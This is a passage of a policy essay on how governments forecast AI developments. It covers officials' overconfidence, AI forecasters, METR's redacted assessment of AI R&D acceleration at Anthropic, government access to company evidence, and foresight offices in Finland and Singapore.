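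Security officials have a different weakness. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) draws on 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were studying at four defence and intelligence colleges, where most officers were expected to reach senior rank. Each official was given 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true.

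Statements that the officials thought 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. The results were similar for civilians and soldiers, for Americans and others, and for estimates given in words and in percentages.

Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability p that someone gives and the result o, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one:

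$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Someone who answers "50%" to everything scores 0.25. Someone who answers "90%" to statements that are true 57% of the time scores

$$0.57 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 0.43 \times (0.9-0)^2 \approx 0.35$$

The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" throughout. They generally gave higher odds to the true statements, so they did know something, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit. Friedman showed a random group a short description of how overconfident earlier officials had been, which took about two minutes to read. This group averaged 0.274, against 0.291 for the others, which is a real gain for so little effort but still worse than answering "50%" every time.

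He also found that officials tend to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they are asked about is true. Half might estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. The answers to such pairs should add up to 100%, but on average they came to 110%.

These were quick survey answers, mostly about present facts, and a formal assessment takes far more care. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. His results are therefore mainly a reason to distrust hunches. They still matter because ministers and generals often rely on hunches when they are in a hurry and seldom find out how accurate those hunches were.

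Todd's finding of too little boldness is compatible with Friedman's finding of too much confidence, because a forecaster can be too sure that progress will be slow. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of making a major mathematical breakthrough by the end of 2027, and the breakthrough came more than a year before that date. Friedman advises people to treat their "10%" as nearer to 40%, which would have moved Todd's estimate in the right direction. The tendency to favour whichever outcome a question names is harder to correct on AI. Officials asked whether AGI will arrive by 2030 may give it better odds than officials asked whether it will fail to arrive by then, so a ministry should put each version to half the group.

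### Asking machines, and whom else to ask

AI systems are now good forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised systems match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question in a contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus, a gap too small to distinguish from luck. The gap was about 20 points in mid-2025. A team of all 274 AI entrants finished 12 points behind the professionals, so a ministry would need to choose its systems by their track records.

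This lets a department afford hundreds of forecasts when it could once pay for only a few. But Alexander points out that nobody yet knows how well AI answers conditional questions, such as what would happen to the stock market if a given party won an election. Ministers mostly need answers to questions of this kind, like whether an export ban would slow a rival or whether a treaty would hold. Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the options ever happens.

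When a ministry uses an AI system to forecast developments in AI, the company that trained the system has a stake in the answer. The ministry could reduce this problem by comparing systems from competing developers. It should also run some of them on its own computers, because a supplier or spy who saw its questions would learn what it is worried about.

The evidence favours consulting different experts for different questions. Company researchers are probably the best guides to what models will do within a year, provided officials allow for some delay and for the company's commercial interests. People who run hospitals, shipyards or army headquarters know more about how long adoption takes. Superforecasters are still useful for questions about governments and wars, where they earned their reputation.

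Officials should keep the groups' forecasts separate. If company staff give a development a 60% chance and superforecasters give it 10%, the average is 35%, which neither group believes. A minister would learn more from seeing both forecasts, because the gap between them shows that people with inside knowledge disagree with people who have good forecasting records. Officials can then look for the assumption that divides the groups and, over time, give more weight to whichever group proves more accurate.

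### What METR saw at Anthropic

Inside knowledge is hard for outsiders to check, as METR's work in 2026 shows. To find out how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks from August and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If the acceleration is large, each generation of models helps build the next one sooner, and a strategy that assumes steady progress will soon be out of date.

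According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which on a simple reading means the company would otherwise have sped up by about a fifth.

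These figures come from the evidence that METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is much better than leaving the gaps unmarked because readers know where to be careful, but they still have to trust METR on the material that influenced it most.

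Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump but otherwise no change of pace. Inside access to recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend.

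METR also reviewed the company's August 2026 risk report, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government that had adopted this threshold as a signpost, and relied on the company to judge whether it had been crossed, might have learned of the dispute almost four months late.

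British legislators then asked for the missing evidence. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, calling the material highly commercially sensitive. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and said the company continues to assess this trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), requested a confidential copy by 11 December in a same-day reply with the same title.

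Anthropic has a serious reason to keep the material from the public, because publishing methods for faster AI research would help every competitor, including less careful ones, and could speed up the race that worries the committee. That reason is weaker against confidential disclosure, although a committee of busy politicians may not keep industrial secrets safe. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee is one model. Its members read classified documents and publish reports with asterisks where the government has removed text.

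### What a government could obtain

Governments can get some evidence that the public cannot, but British officials depend heavily on companies' goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in British policy that include the lack of legal powers to demand access to models and of independent verification of companies' safety claims. Commons committees can formally demand documents but have little means of forcing a company to comply, particularly one based abroad.

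Other governments are better placed to get information from AI developers. The US Congress can issue a subpoena, as Mowshowitz recommends. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents about general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, although the law may not cover a system that a company uses only in its own research department. Governments can also lose such powers. In 2023, President Biden ordered American developers to report their safety tests on the largest models to the government, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

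A government's largest advantage would be its ability to compare developers, whereas METR studied a single company. A state with legal powers could collect the same few measures from every developer each quarter, such as the share of research tasks that AI completes unaided, the computing power spent on research, and the time between a model's first internal use and its release. It could then tell whether a speed-up was general or confined to one laboratory. No outside evaluator could match its ability to compare the companies' figures with intelligence on foreign developers and with records of chip sales and electricity use.

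More data would not settle every question. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. A ministry would need staff who could argue with company scientists, and such people are hard to hire on public salaries. Holding the data would also make the ministry a target for spies. A defence department that learned how to accelerate AI research might use that knowledge to race rivals rather than to prepare.

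### Offices that closed and offices that lasted

A forecasting office can build a track record only if it stays open. The American group behind Global Trends was closed in August 2025 as part of a plan to cut the staff of the intelligence director's office by more than 40%. In May, the director, Tulsi Gabbard, had dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who had led the futures group when it produced the 2021 edition. The council had just contradicted a claim by the President about a Venezuelan gang. Gabbard's office said that she was ending the politicisation of intelligence.

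Outsiders could not judge her charge of political bias without reading the group's unpublished draft. The council was unusually willing to review its own past editions, but this did not protect the group. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which was more than 50 years old, and asked for a plan to rebuild it around his own priorities.

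Finland does part of its foresight work in parliament. In 1993, during a deep recession, legislators set up a Committee for the Future to answer a government report on the country's long-term prospects, and in 2000 they made it permanent. Its 17 members come from different parties. Each government sends parliament a report on the future during its term, and the committee prepares parliament's response. A minister who disliked the committee's conclusions could not simply close it, and legislators who serve on it carry its ideas into later posts.

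But the committee has little control over money, and its influence on particular decisions is hard to trace. Finland had masks in store when COVID-19 arrived, but a separate emergency supplies agency had kept them. This is consistent with the French and American experience, in which stocks depended more on maintenance than on foresight.

Singapore keeps foresight close to the prime minister. Its defence ministry tried scenario planning in the 1980s, and the Prime Minister's Office acquired its own scenario team in 1995. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, officials added a programme to scan for early signs of danger, and in 2009 they set up the Centre for Strategic Futures, which later joined the prime minister's strategy group. Its position there gives the centre quick access to decision-makers. The centre also trains officials from other departments, so its methods do not depend on a single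 office. But one party has governed Singapore since 1959, so the centre has never been tested under a new government hostile to it. The government also keeps much of its scenario work private.

A foresight office's survival is therefore an ambiguous sign, because it may last by being useful, by having legal protection or by never saying anything unwelcome. Finland's arrangement gives such an office the most protection, and Singapore's gives it the most direct influence. A larger country could copy both by having a unit near the cabinet also send its forecasts to a cross-party committee.

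### Secrecy and embarrassment

Ministers have two main objections to publishing candid forecasts. One is that forecasts could show adversaries where a country is weak. The other is that a published probability could limit ministers' choices. If the government published a 40% chance that AI would eliminate a fifth of office jobs, the opposition would demand a plan, and the government might have to spend money on something that probably won't happen.

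Fear of embarrassing ministers is a weaker reason not to publish forecasts than it seems, because a minister can reasonably answer that a 40% risk justifies some cheap preparation and no more. British chancellors have worked with published forecasts they do not control since 2010. The need for secrecy is a good reason not to publish on some subjects, but a government can still hold forecasters to account for secret forecasts in at least three ways.

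One way for a state to make its AI forecasts more credible is to publish them after a delay. The US Federal Reserve releases its staff's economic forecasts about five years later, which has allowed economists to compare them with private ones. Christina and David Romer found in 2000 that the Fed's staff had predicted inflation better than commercial forecasters. Five years is too long for AI, but the models discussed in a forecast go out of date quickly, so a delay of 12 to 18 months might protect most of the sensitive information. Information about weaknesses in weapons that stay in service for decades would need a longer delay.

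A state could also use classified scoring, in which officials record forecasts in secret and publish only how accurate they were. The Canadian study cited by Friedman shows that this is possible, since it covered more than 1,500 intelligence forecasts without revealing their contents. Even a small number of forecasts can reveal serious overconfidence. Suppose an office makes 20 independent forecasts with 90% confidence and treats 15 or fewer correct ones as a warning. A well-calibrated office would trigger the warning about 4% of the time, while one as overconfident as Friedman's officials would trigger it about 97% of the time. Forecasts about AI are seldom independent, because one surprise can make many of them wrong at once, so a real office would need more forecasts on more varied subjects.

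Coyne and colleagues propose a related assessment for Australia, a classified yearly review of how quickly departments combine information, make decisions and recover from shocks. It would measure how departments respond to surprises rather than how accurate forecasts are. The government would need both measures to know whether a failure began with the analysts or with the people they advised.

The remaining option is an outside audit. Auditors with security clearance could read the full forecasts, check that nobody had changed them afterwards, and tell legislators whether the responsible minister had replied. The auditors would need to choose which forecasts to score, since the forecasting office could leave out its worst ones. They should also report to parliament rather than to the department, because a minister who can close the forecasting office can usually close an internal auditor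 too.
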